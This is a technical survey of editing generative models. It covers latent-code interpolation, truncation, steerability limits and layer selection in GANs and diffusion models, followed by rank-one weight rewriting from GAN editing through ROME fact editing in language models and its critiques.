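Diffusion and flow-matching models start from random noise and turn it into an image over many steps. The starting noise corresponds to z, and mixing two noise samples along a straight line causes the same problem on a larger scale. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the noise has 36,864 numbers, so its length is close to 192. The midpoint of a straight line between two samples has a length of about 136, which is about 80 standard deviations below the typical length.

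Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, proposed a correction that works for any number of codes. If the codes are independent random draws with mean zero, the weighted sum c₁z₁ + … + c_K z_K has the right distribution after division by

√(c₁² + … + c_K²)

For the midpoint of two codes, both weights are ½ and the divisor is 0.707, so dividing by it restores the length from 7.1 to 10. For the average of three codes, as in the DCGAN face arithmetic, the correction multiplies the average by √3.

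To compare methods, Bodin and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion backwards on ImageNet photographs to find the noise that would produce each one. They formed 1,250 pairs of photographs from the same category, mixed each pair's noise, and checked whether a classifier still recognised the category in the resulting images.

| Method | Category recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 |
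| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Search for a path of likely lengths | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Division by the root of the squared weights | 67.4% | 38.9 |

This is much stronger evidence for White's argument than his own rows of pictures. The last method is only slightly better than slerp, as expected, because both follow the same arc at different speeds when the two codes are at right angles. Its main advantage is that it can mix more than two codes at once, which slerp can't.

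Bodin and colleagues also showed that a code of typical length can still fail to produce a good image. A vector whose numbers are all equal, scaled to the most likely length, produced no usable picture. They therefore tested whether the numbers in a code were spread like random draws from a normal distribution. Many codes that reproduced a photograph almost perfectly failed this test, and mixing such codes often gave poor images. Anyone editing a real photograph could run the same test on its code first. But the rescaling formula doesn't help with attribute directions, because it assumes that every vector in the sum is a random draw, which a smile vector is not.

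*Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction during training. Its models compress an image into a grid of short vectors, then learn to turn noise into such vectors, normally along straight lines. Both the noise and the image vectors lie in shells, and the straight lines pass between 1.4 and 2.5 standard deviations outside the nearer shell, depending on the compression network. When all the vectors were given the same length and the model was trained along arcs instead, it reached an FID of 30 in less than half as many training steps.

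They also swapped either the lengths or the directions of vectors between images of the same category. Swapping the directions changed the decoded picture almost as much as replacing the whole vectors, while swapping the lengths barely changed it. This seems to conflict with White's explanation, but the swapped lengths all came from real images, so the test doesn't show what would happen at a length far outside the normal range.

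### Trading variety for quality

Users of GANs often shorten codes on purpose. In BigGAN, Brock and colleagues used a method they called the truncation trick. They drew z as usual but redrew every coordinate whose absolute value exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold improved individual images but made them more alike.

The Inception Score rose steadily as the threshold fell, because it doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a category. FID improved at first, then became much worse as the images grew too similar.

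Truncation shortens codes, yet it can improve the pictures. With a threshold of 1, a code of 100 numbers has a length of about 5.4, even shorter than the midpoint of a straight line between two codes. Truncation worked on only 16% of the models that Brock and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, and some of the larger ones produced oversaturated images when truncated. With an extra training term that discourages overlap between a layer's filters, the share rose to 60%. An unusual length is therefore a warning sign, but some generators still produce good images from such codes.

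In StyleGAN, truncation moves w toward the average of all w vectors, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, and setting ψ = 0 makes every image the same average face. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that truncation removed nearly all visible faults from faces, but also turned them toward the camera, flattened the lighting, made facial hair much rarer and lightened skin. In generators that take a requested category, truncation can gradually erase the request, because the overall average belongs to no category. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) avoids this by moving w toward the average for the requested category, such as flower paintings.

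Truncation also changes the strength of an edit. If one first adds αd to w and then truncates, the result is

w̄ + ψ(w − w̄) + ψαd

so with ψ = 0.7 the edit has only 70% of its intended strength. Adding the direction after truncation avoids this. In either case, a strength that works at one value of ψ may be wrong at another.

### How far a generator can zoom, shift and recolour

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured the limits of editing with changes that ordinary software can make to any picture, such as zooming in or moving the contents sideways. This let them produce a target image for every edit without labels. They found each direction d by minimising

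E[ L(G(z + αd), edit(G(z), α)) ]

Here edit(G(z), α) is the generated image zoomed, shifted or recoloured by an amount α, and L is the squared difference between the pixels. Shifting an image leaves part of the target empty, so they compared only the visible part and let the generator fill in the rest. BigGAN added sky above a daisy when it moved down and grass below it when it moved up. They trained each direction on 20,000 random codes and shared it across all of BigGAN's categories.

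An object detector then measured the main object's position and size. The object's centre was usually in the middle of unedited images. Shifting could move the most common position to anywhere between 30% and 70% of the width or height. FID rose sharply when the requested vertical shift exceeded 150 pixels. Zooming had less and less effect as α increased, and FID got worse beyond a factor of eight in either direction. A Persian cat stopped growing at a certain size however large α was, and a pizza did not rotate at any value of α.

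The same direction also worked better on some categories than on others. One colour direction could turn a red sports car blue but not a fire engine, and a redness direction recoloured jellyfish but left goldfinches yellow. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were the cause, since almost all fire engines are red. For 100 categories, they compared how much a property varied in the photographs with how far the edit could shift that property's average in the generated images, keeping α small enough that FID stayed below 22.

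| Correlation with variation in the photographs | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved path | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All the trends were statistically significant, but the variety of the photographs was only one of several influences. It accounts for 8% of the differences between categories where the correlation is 0.28, and 36% where it is 0.60. The curved paths, which a network produced by computing a new step at each point, got closer to the requested zoom than straight paths did, but the images looked less realistic.

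The effect of an edit also depends on the generator's design. In StyleGAN, moving w could produce green faces, although the training photographs contained none. In BigGAN, changing the colours often changed the content too, for example by making a dormant volcano erupt.

#### Extending the range

Jahanian and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help by changing the data, since a correlation across categories couldn't show this. They trained a DCGAN on handwritten digits, once with the normal images and once with shifted, zoomed and rotated copies added. Large edits made the first generator's digits patchy, while the second generator's digits kept their shape and came closer to the target. Training the generator and the direction together reduced the error further, because the latent space could then adapt so that a straight step produced the edit.

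This is better evidence of cause than the correlations, but it comes from very simple images. With the same approach on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, none of the generators produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst. It also requires retraining, which most people who edit a generator want to avoid.

### Objects the generator leaves out

An edit of any strength can't add an object that the generator can't draw. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looks for such objects by running a segmentation network on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images and comparing the average area that each kind of object covers. People, cars and fences covered too little area in images from a Progressive GAN trained on churches. A StyleGAN trained on bedrooms matched the real images much better, but still underrepresented doors, wardrobes and people.

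To summarise the differences, Bau and colleagues applied the FID formula to the area of each object instead of Inception's features. On bedroom images, this Fréchet segmentation distance was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Unlike FID, it lets researchers see which objects are responsible for a bad score.

A low count could mean that the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network misses them, or that it doesn't draw them at all. To find out, the group took photographs with people in them and searched for the hidden activations that would reproduce each photograph most closely. They used only the later layers, f, in this search, because the whole generator, f(h(z)), can't draw anything that f can't. In the closest matches, large human figures were missing, and the scene was drawn as if nobody had been there. The search could have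 failed to find activations that draw a person, but that seems unlikely to explain everything, because the search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly.

It makes sense to count the people in a few thousand of a church generator's images before looking for a "more people" direction, because a classifier trained on random codes will return some direction even if the images contain hardly any people.

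An edit can also fail even when the generator can draw the result. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) distinguishes what a model can produce from what users can get it to produce. In its user study of text-to-image models, people were consistently poor at steering toward a desired image. Counting objects detects only limits on what the model can produce.

### Choosing the layers

GANSpace's users found the right range of layers for an edit by trial and error. *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (Yang, Shen and Zhou, 2019) measured this range in a 14-layer StyleGAN trained on a mix of bedroom, living room and dining room images.

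They scored 500,000 generated images with existing classifiers for the type of room and for 102 attributes such as "indoor lighting" or "wood". For layout, they measured how far the vertical line where two walls meet was from the centre of the picture. They then found a direction n for each property with an SVM, as InterFaceGAN does, moved 1,000 new codes along it, and scored the images again:

Δs = average of max(F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0)

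F is the classifier's score and λ = 2. In StyleGAN, they did this separately for each layer's styles. Layout responded most to changes in the first two layers, room type and objects to changes in the next four, attributes to the next six, and colour to the last two.

Twenty people then looked at edits made in each group of layers and chose the group that suited each property best.

| Property | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–6 | Layers 7–12 | Layers 13–14 |
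|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Attributes | 0% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Colours | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

People's choices agree with the classifiers, which matters because the classifiers also supplied the directions.

When Yang and colleagues applied the indoor-lighting direction at all layers, it also changed the furniture. When they applied it only to layers 7 to 12, it brightened the room and didn't change the furniture. They also applied four directions, for layout, objects, lighting and colour, to only the first two layers, and each one changed the layout. So the choice of layers can determine which property changes, even if the direction was meant to change a different one. A strong edit in the wrong layers can make a good direction look bad.

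Editing layers 3 to 6 to change the room type turned a living room's sofa into a bed but left the ceiling, the floor and even a lamp in place. This is ideal for a user who wants a different room with the same layout.

The ranges don't carry over exactly to other generators. Shen and colleagues found that age is spread over six layers in StyleGAN's faces. Scene attributes in BigGAN responded best to edits in the upper half of its 12 layers. Progressive GAN's latent code offers no choice of layer.

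### Checking an edit

Before looking at any results, it helps to fix a list of random codes, perhaps 1,000, and generate each image without the edit and at several strengths. In StyleGAN, the random noise should also stay the same, or individual hairs will move for reasons unrelated to the edit. One can then choose the largest α that passes the following four checks. The checks need repeating at each strength because side effects and damage often grow faster than the intended change.

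#### Did the target change?

Researchers usually measure an edit's effect by the average change in a classifier's score for the attribute, or in the area a segmentation network assigns to an object. The classifier's score is less convincing if the same classifier also labeled the images used to find the direction, so it is better to use a second classifier or ask people to judge the results.

Yang and colleagues average the change in score across images, but their formula counts every decrease as zero. If an edit raises the score by 0.1 in half the images and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the average change is zero, but the formula gives 0.05. The formula is therefore better for ranking attributes than for testing whether an edit works.

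A direction's classification accuracy can't replace this check. In a bedroom generator, the worst of the group's SVMs was for "railroad", and it still classified 72.3% of images correctly. The attribute classifier gives every bedroom some railroad score, and the SVM can learn to predict small differences in that score even though there are no railways to add. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare attributes. White's vector for baldness classified 98% of celebrity faces correctly, but so few celebrities are bald that always answering "no" would do about as well.

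#### Did anything else change?

Researchers can measure an edit's side effects by scoring the other attributes before and after it. To compare two methods, they should first match how much each changes the target attribute, as Wu and colleagues did. Otherwise the weaker edit will seem to have fewer side effects. Yang and colleagues found that changing a room's layout hardly affected its other attributes, but adding indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting.

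This check misses changes in any attribute that has no classifier. Side effects can also cancel out in the average if an edit makes some faces older and others younger. Averaging the absolute value of each change reveals them.

Another useful check is to apply the edit to images that shouldn't need it. *MidSteer* (2026) reports such a test of CASteer, a method for steering image generators, with an edit meant to replace violence with peace. As the strength rose from 1 to 5, the peace score of violent images rose from 50.1 to 56.2, but the FID for pictures of nature worsened from 25.9 to 70.5. The peace score of pictures that were already peaceful fell from 63.5 without steering to 52.1 at strength 5.

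#### Is the image still realistic?

FID is the standard measure, and a sharp rise in it as α increases is a useful warning. But FID compares the edited images with a reference set, so it can also rise because the edit worked. If an edit makes everyone in a set of portraits look 80 years old, the set no longer resembles the training photographs, even if every face is flawless. Comparing the edited portraits with real photographs of old people would be fairer, if enough of them exist.

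FID can also be low for a generator that leaves out difficult objects, and it depends on which of Inception's layers supplies the features. Bodin and colleagues used 2,048 high-level features to compare slerp with a path-search method. The method's inventors had used 64 low-level features, which don't necessarily track visual quality. The path search beat slerp in its inventors' tests but lost to it in Bodin and colleagues' tests, though the choice of features may not be the only reason.

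A second measure detects edits that make all images alike. Jahanian and colleagues computed the perceptual distance between pairs of edited images, using a network trained to judge visual similarity. The distance fell as α approached its limit, which showed that different starting images were converging, though each might still look realistic by itself. People can judge realism directly, but they should see edited and unedited images mixed together without knowing which is which.

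#### Does it work on unselected samples?

The simplest measure is the share of images on the fixed list for which the edit passes the other three checks. With a small sample, the true failure rate can be higher than people tend to assume. If an edit works on all 20 randomly chosen images, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Randomly selected images may not be typical either. Karras and colleagues published a page of StyleGAN faces that they described as uncurated, but they had generated them with truncation (ψ = 0.7) in the layers up to 32×32. They disclosed this and computed all their FIDs without truncation, so the faces on the page look better than those used to compute the scores. An edit tested only on truncated faces may fail on less typical ones.

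An edit can also have a high overall success rate but never work on some categories. A recolouring direction that succeeds on 90% of vehicles may fail on every fire engine, so the results should be broken down by category. Real photographs need a separate test, because even when the generator reproduces a photograph closely, edits to that copy can work badly.

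## Writing an edit into the weights, from GANs to language models

The edits described so far last for only one run of the generator. Someone who wants spires instead of domes on every church has to find the dome and repeat the edit in each new image. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights of a single layer so that the generator produced spires where it would have produced domes. Two years later, researchers used almost the same formula to change facts in a language model.

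### A layer as a memory

At any one position of an activation map, the values of all the channels form a vector, which Bau and colleagues call a key, k. In a layer that turns 512 channels into 256 with a 3×3 convolution, the key has 512 numbers. The layer multiplies it by its weights and adds the result to a 3×3 patch of the next layer's maps. This result has 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers, and it is the value, v. The layer's weights therefore form a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and

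v = Wk

In a generator trained on images of churches, the same key matches similar places in many images, such as the tops of towers, and its value produces a small part of what appears there. Replacing that value should change tower tops in every image the generator makes.

If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, W can store the pairs without error as a sum, v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …. Multiplying W by k₁ then gives exactly v₁, because the other terms are zero. But at most 512 keys of 512 numbers each can be perpendicular to each other, and a generator processes far more. Bau and colleagues therefore assume that the trained W minimises the total squared error over all the old pairs.

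### The rank-one update

Suppose the key k should now produce a new value v. The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k = v exactly while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible. Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. Dividing C by the number of keys gives their second moment, the average of kkᵀ over the old keys. The scale of C later cancels out.

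1. W minimises the old error, so the gradient of the error is zero there, which gives WC = VKᵀ.
2. W′ minimises the same error under the constraint W′k = v. A Lagrange multiplier, the vector Λ, adds one term: W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and since C is symmetric,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

4. Putting this into W′k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

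The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The old values V no longer appear in the formula, which matters because nobody has a list of them. The edit requires only the current weights, the new pair and C, which one can estimate once from a sample of activations.

In a simple example, W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer returns every key unchanged. The formula gives Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix sends k to v and still sends the key (0, 1) to itself.

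The edit doesn't change the output for the second key, because that key is perpendicular to the first. The key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both, used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0, 1.4), a shift of 0.6Λ. In general, the output for a key q shifts by Λ times the dot product of C⁻¹k and q. An edit made on one dome therefore also works on other domes, whose keys are similar, but it can also change anything else with an overlapping key.

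C reduces the spillover by weakening the update along the direction in which the old keys vary most. Suppose they vary mostly along the first coordinate, with C = diag(9, 1), and the key to be changed is (1, 1). If C were the identity, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive half of the change. With C = diag(9, 1), (1, 0) receives a tenth of it and (0, 1) receives nine tenths.

A real generator layer also applies normalisation and other nonlinear steps after the multiplication, so the formula for Λ no longer holds exactly. Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k and searched for Λ by gradient descent.

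### What the edits did to GANs

In their editing program, a user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places in other images. The pasted object supplies the new value, and the marked places determine the direction of the update. One edit to a StyleGAN2 takes about eight seconds. After a user pasted a rider's helmet onto one horse and marked four other heads, the generator drew hats on horses in many poses, although no horse in the training photographs wore one.

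Bau and colleagues measured three edits on 10,000 images each, comparing their method with ordinary fine-tuning toward the same examples. The table shows two of these edits, adding smiles to faces and turning domes into spires. "Change elsewhere" is the perceptual distance between the original and edited images outside the mouth or the dome.

| | Smiling faces | Change elsewhere | Dome pixels turned into spires | Change elsewhere |
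|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 78.4% | | | |
| Restricted update of one layer | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning one layer freely | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 |

The restriction made the smile edit weaker than free fine-tuning of the same layer, but it prevented most of the damage. For spires it was better on both measures. (The spire edit used ten directions instead of one. The third edit, a true rank-one change, turned 48.7% of dome pixels into trees.)

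In a user study, online workers judged which of two images looked more realistic, with 1,000 judgements for each pair of methods. They chose the result of fine-tuning all weights over the restricted edit in only 8.7% of comparisons for smiles and 27.1% for spires. They preferred the unmodified generator's faces to the edited ones in 50.9% of comparisons, but this near-tie is less impressive than it looks because most of the faces were already smiling. They preferred the original churches to the edited ones in 63.8% of comparisons, so adding spires made the images somewhat less realistic.

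Another edit removed the text that a church generator had learned from watermarked photographs. Out of 1,000 images, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most correlated with text, as in *GAN Dissection*, left six cases at the bottom. Switching off 60 left four but began to distort the buildings. A rank-one update removed every case. Its target was an image that the 30-unit ablation had cleaned successfully, yet the update generalised better than the ablation. Evidently, the model had a direction for text that could be edited, even though no set of units isolated text cleanly.

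Weight edits can also break rules that the generator normally follows. A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens brightens the tabletops when someone adds windows. Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens with and without windows, marked the reflections, and searched for a rank-one weight change that swapped bright reflections for dim ones. In the pictures they give as evidence, adding windows after this edit made the tables darker.

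To choose a layer, they drew small patches of features in isolation and checked whether the results resembled patches cut from complete images. Layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 passed this test. For the reflections, they tried every layer and kept the one with the lowest error.

### Image classifiers

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the same update to image classifiers. To get a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they took a photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They used the features of the snow before the chosen layer as the keys and the features of the original road after that layer as the values, so the edited layer produced road features when it received snow features.

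This single artificial example reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example did not. The edit caused three more errors among the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. In a second test, a sheet of paper with "iPod" written on it led CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label household objects as iPods. Mapping the written word to a blank area corrected all of these errors.

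In a larger set of artificial tests, editing with three examples from one class often reduced the errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually helped the class in the examples and harmed the others. The editing method needs more data than those three examples, however, because Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using separate validation images that included other classes.

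### ROME and facts in language models

The 2020 GAN paper ended by suggesting that people would also want to rewrite language models such as GPT-3. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) edited language models with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Each fact in its experiments has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle".

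#### Locating the fact

They first looked for the place where the model recalls the fact, using a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

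In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues then restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately, in groups of ten layers. At that token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up the subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

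#### Writing the new fact

The feed-forward part consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ROME treats the second matrix as the memory. The key is the vector that enters this matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts, each placed before the subject's name. The token position takes the place of the image position used in the GAN work.

With a language model there is no picture to copy the value from, so gradient descent searches for a vector that, in place of the feed-forward output at that token, makes the model give the new answer. A second term penalises changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that it still describes a tower as a tower, for example. Since no nonlinear step follows the second matrix, the formula for Λ holds exactly. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

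| | GAN | Image classifier | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Features at an image position | Features of the altered surface | Feed-forward activations at the subject's last token |
| New value | Copied from another generated image | Taken from the original photograph | Found by gradient descent |
| Λ | Search | Search | Formula |
| Choice of layer | Drawing test, or trying each layer | Validation images | Causal tracing |

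#### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, and inserted 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL one at a time. They counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, for the original prompt and for paraphrases. They also counted how often the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect.

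| | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These scores compare only two answers, so a success doesn't mean that the new answer was the model's most likely one. The generated texts suggest that it often was. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts about 50 edited facts. They chose ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as those from limited fine-tuning, but tended to find ROME's texts less fluent.

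*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### Does tracing find the right layer?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stored facts. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, roughly where tracing had located the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether this match also held for individual facts. If it did, and tracing placed one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, editing should work best at layer 5 for the first and at layer 17 for the second.

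"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and edited each one at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

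ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The last layer must also account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of success, a second model, other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It did best in an artificial task that copied the set-up of tracing itself, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject.

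They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 18 each add 2 to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even if tracing correctly identified the role of layers 16 to 18. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, there is no reason to expect tracing a fact to reveal the best layer to edit.

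Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights.

Later work mostly supports their criticism. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are single examples, but a method that stores the fact in one layer would have to choose one of these layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while examples of the same rules had their strongest effects in layers 13 to 15.

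*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares how tracing scores and editing success vary across layers in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The two were almost perfectly correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly correlated in Dream (0.33), where editing worked over a much wider range of layers. Three ways of locating facts agreed in both models, so a fault in tracing alone can't explain the difference. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers rather than individual facts.

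Papers still differ in how they choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses tracing, *CounterMoral* (2026) uses a software package's default layer, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients because of the evidence against tracing.

The update formula moved from GANs to language models almost unchanged, and the exact solution fits a transformer's feed-forward part better than a GAN layer. The disputed claim is that tracing a fact to one place shows where to change it. The GAN and classifier researchers also edited a single layer, but they chose it by testing how well it worked. Language model researchers would benefit from returning to that practice.

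### Facts that follow from the edit

If a model learns that Ann's brother is Ben, it should also name Ann as Ben's sister. If it learns that Ben has changed jobs, it should also change its answer to "Where does Ann's brother work?" Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues (2024) with the first systematic test of them and describes logical consequences as the hardest kind.

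*SUIT* (2025) reports scores on this test for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. It compares its method with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, and with AlphaEdit, which restricts updates to directions that should preserve existing knowledge.

| Share of correct answers | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, subject under another name | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
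| Further fact about the new object | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Logical consequence | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Question that starts from another subject | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Models edited with AlphaEdit or SUIT always gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but got at most about a quarter of its logical consequences right. MEMIT's other scores are hard to interpret because models edited with it failed most questions about the edited fact.

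The order of a transformer's layers may explain part of the difficulty. To answer "Where is the tallest building in the world?", the model must first identify the building and then look up its location in a later layer. If an edit writes the location only into an early layer, that layer has already run by the time the model identifies the building. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore writes copies of the same fact into several layers between the 5th and the 20th. If this is right, the best layer for a fact depends on the question, which is another reason to doubt that the fact is stored in a single place.

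Another approach edits related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports an average score 9.4% above the best earlier method on 200 questions that needed two to four steps, with the largest gain on four-step questions. But the edit included the other changed facts in each chain, so the model learned to combine them, which is easier than working out what else must change.

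### Repeated edits

A second edit can undo most of the first. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit sent (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose a second edit, with C still the identity, sends the key (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0). The formula gives Λ = (1, 0) − (0, 1.4) = (1, −1.4). The dot product of the first key with the new one is 0.6, so the first key's value moves by 0.6Λ, from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.16).

Solving for both edits at once would satisfy both exactly, but the key (0, 1), whose output the first edit had not changed, would then give (1.25, −0.75). In two dimensions, the outputs for two independent keys determine the output for every other key, so a third can't be chosen independently. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but thousands of edits can cause similar conflicts.

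*HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of this in Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. After many edits, models edited with earlier methods, including AlphaEdit, often produced broken text or lost the first facts they had received. HiEdit chooses different layers for different facts, and its sample answers remained correct after 20,000 edits. The method's inventors selected the samples, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than that HiEdit solves it.

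Other papers try to protect old knowledge by changing how the update is computed. *LOKI* (2026) restricts each change to directions that the existing weights hardly use, and reports gains of up to 14% over earlier methods. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) proposes an algorithm that, after each new edit, produces exactly the same weights as solving for all the edits so far at once. This removes the loss caused by the order of the edits, but not the conflict over limited room.

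One can also supply the new facts as text and leave the weights alone. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) has the model pick the relevant facts from a list and reason from them step by step, and reports an average improvement of 17.64% over an earlier method on multi-step questions. This looks better when follow-up questions matter and the new facts fit into the prompt. Run-time steering vectors also leave the weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts how easily they can be undone as an advantage over fine-tuning. A single rank-one edit is also easy to undo by subtracting the matrix it added, but damage spread over thousands of edits is much harder to trace to any one of them.

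## How language model researchers took up the GAN work

The path from GAN rewriting to ROME is easy to document because David Bau worked on both and the formula hardly changed. Other similarities between GAN editing and language model steering are harder to interpret, since two groups can arrive at a method independently or take it from a common source. One such source is word vectors, which gave Radford and colleagues the idea for DCGAN's face arithmetic and were also known to language model researchers. The best evidence of influence is a paper's statement of where its idea came from, followed by a shared author and then similar mathematics.

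### Plug and Play networks

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, combined an image generator G with a separate network C that evaluates its pictures. C can be an ImageNet classifier, which lets the user choose any of 1,000 categories, or an image-captioning network, which lets the user describe the picture in a sentence. The method is called "plug and play" because C can be replaced without retraining G. They trained G partly as a GAN, against a discriminator, and partly to reconstruct photographs from a code h, a vector of 4,096 activations from a hidden layer of an image classifier.

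To draw a piano, the method starts from some h, generates G(h), and has C compute the probability of "piano". It then passes the gradient back through C and G to h, and repeats the update

h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log C(G(h))/∂h + noise

The middle term, with weight ε₂, raises the classifier's piano score for the picture. R is a network that removes noise from codes, so R(h) − h points toward more typical codes. Without some pull toward realistic images, searching for a high classifier score can produce pictures that people can't recognise. The random noise adds variety. An earlier method by some of the same researchers had neither the noise nor a learned R and tended to produce one composition per category. For the cardoon, a relative of the thistle, this was a close-up of a single plant on a green background.

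Nguyen and colleagues tested only images but expected the approach to work for other kinds of data. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues applied it to text in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). They write that their method, PPLM, works "in a similar manner" to the image method and that the earlier sampling procedure inspired theirs. Jason Yosinski co-wrote both papers. In PPLM, GPT-2, with 345 million weights, replaces the image generator G. The judge is either a list of words on a topic or a linear classifier with about a thousand weights per attribute.

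Both methods rest on the same formula, in which x is the picture or text and a is the attribute:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

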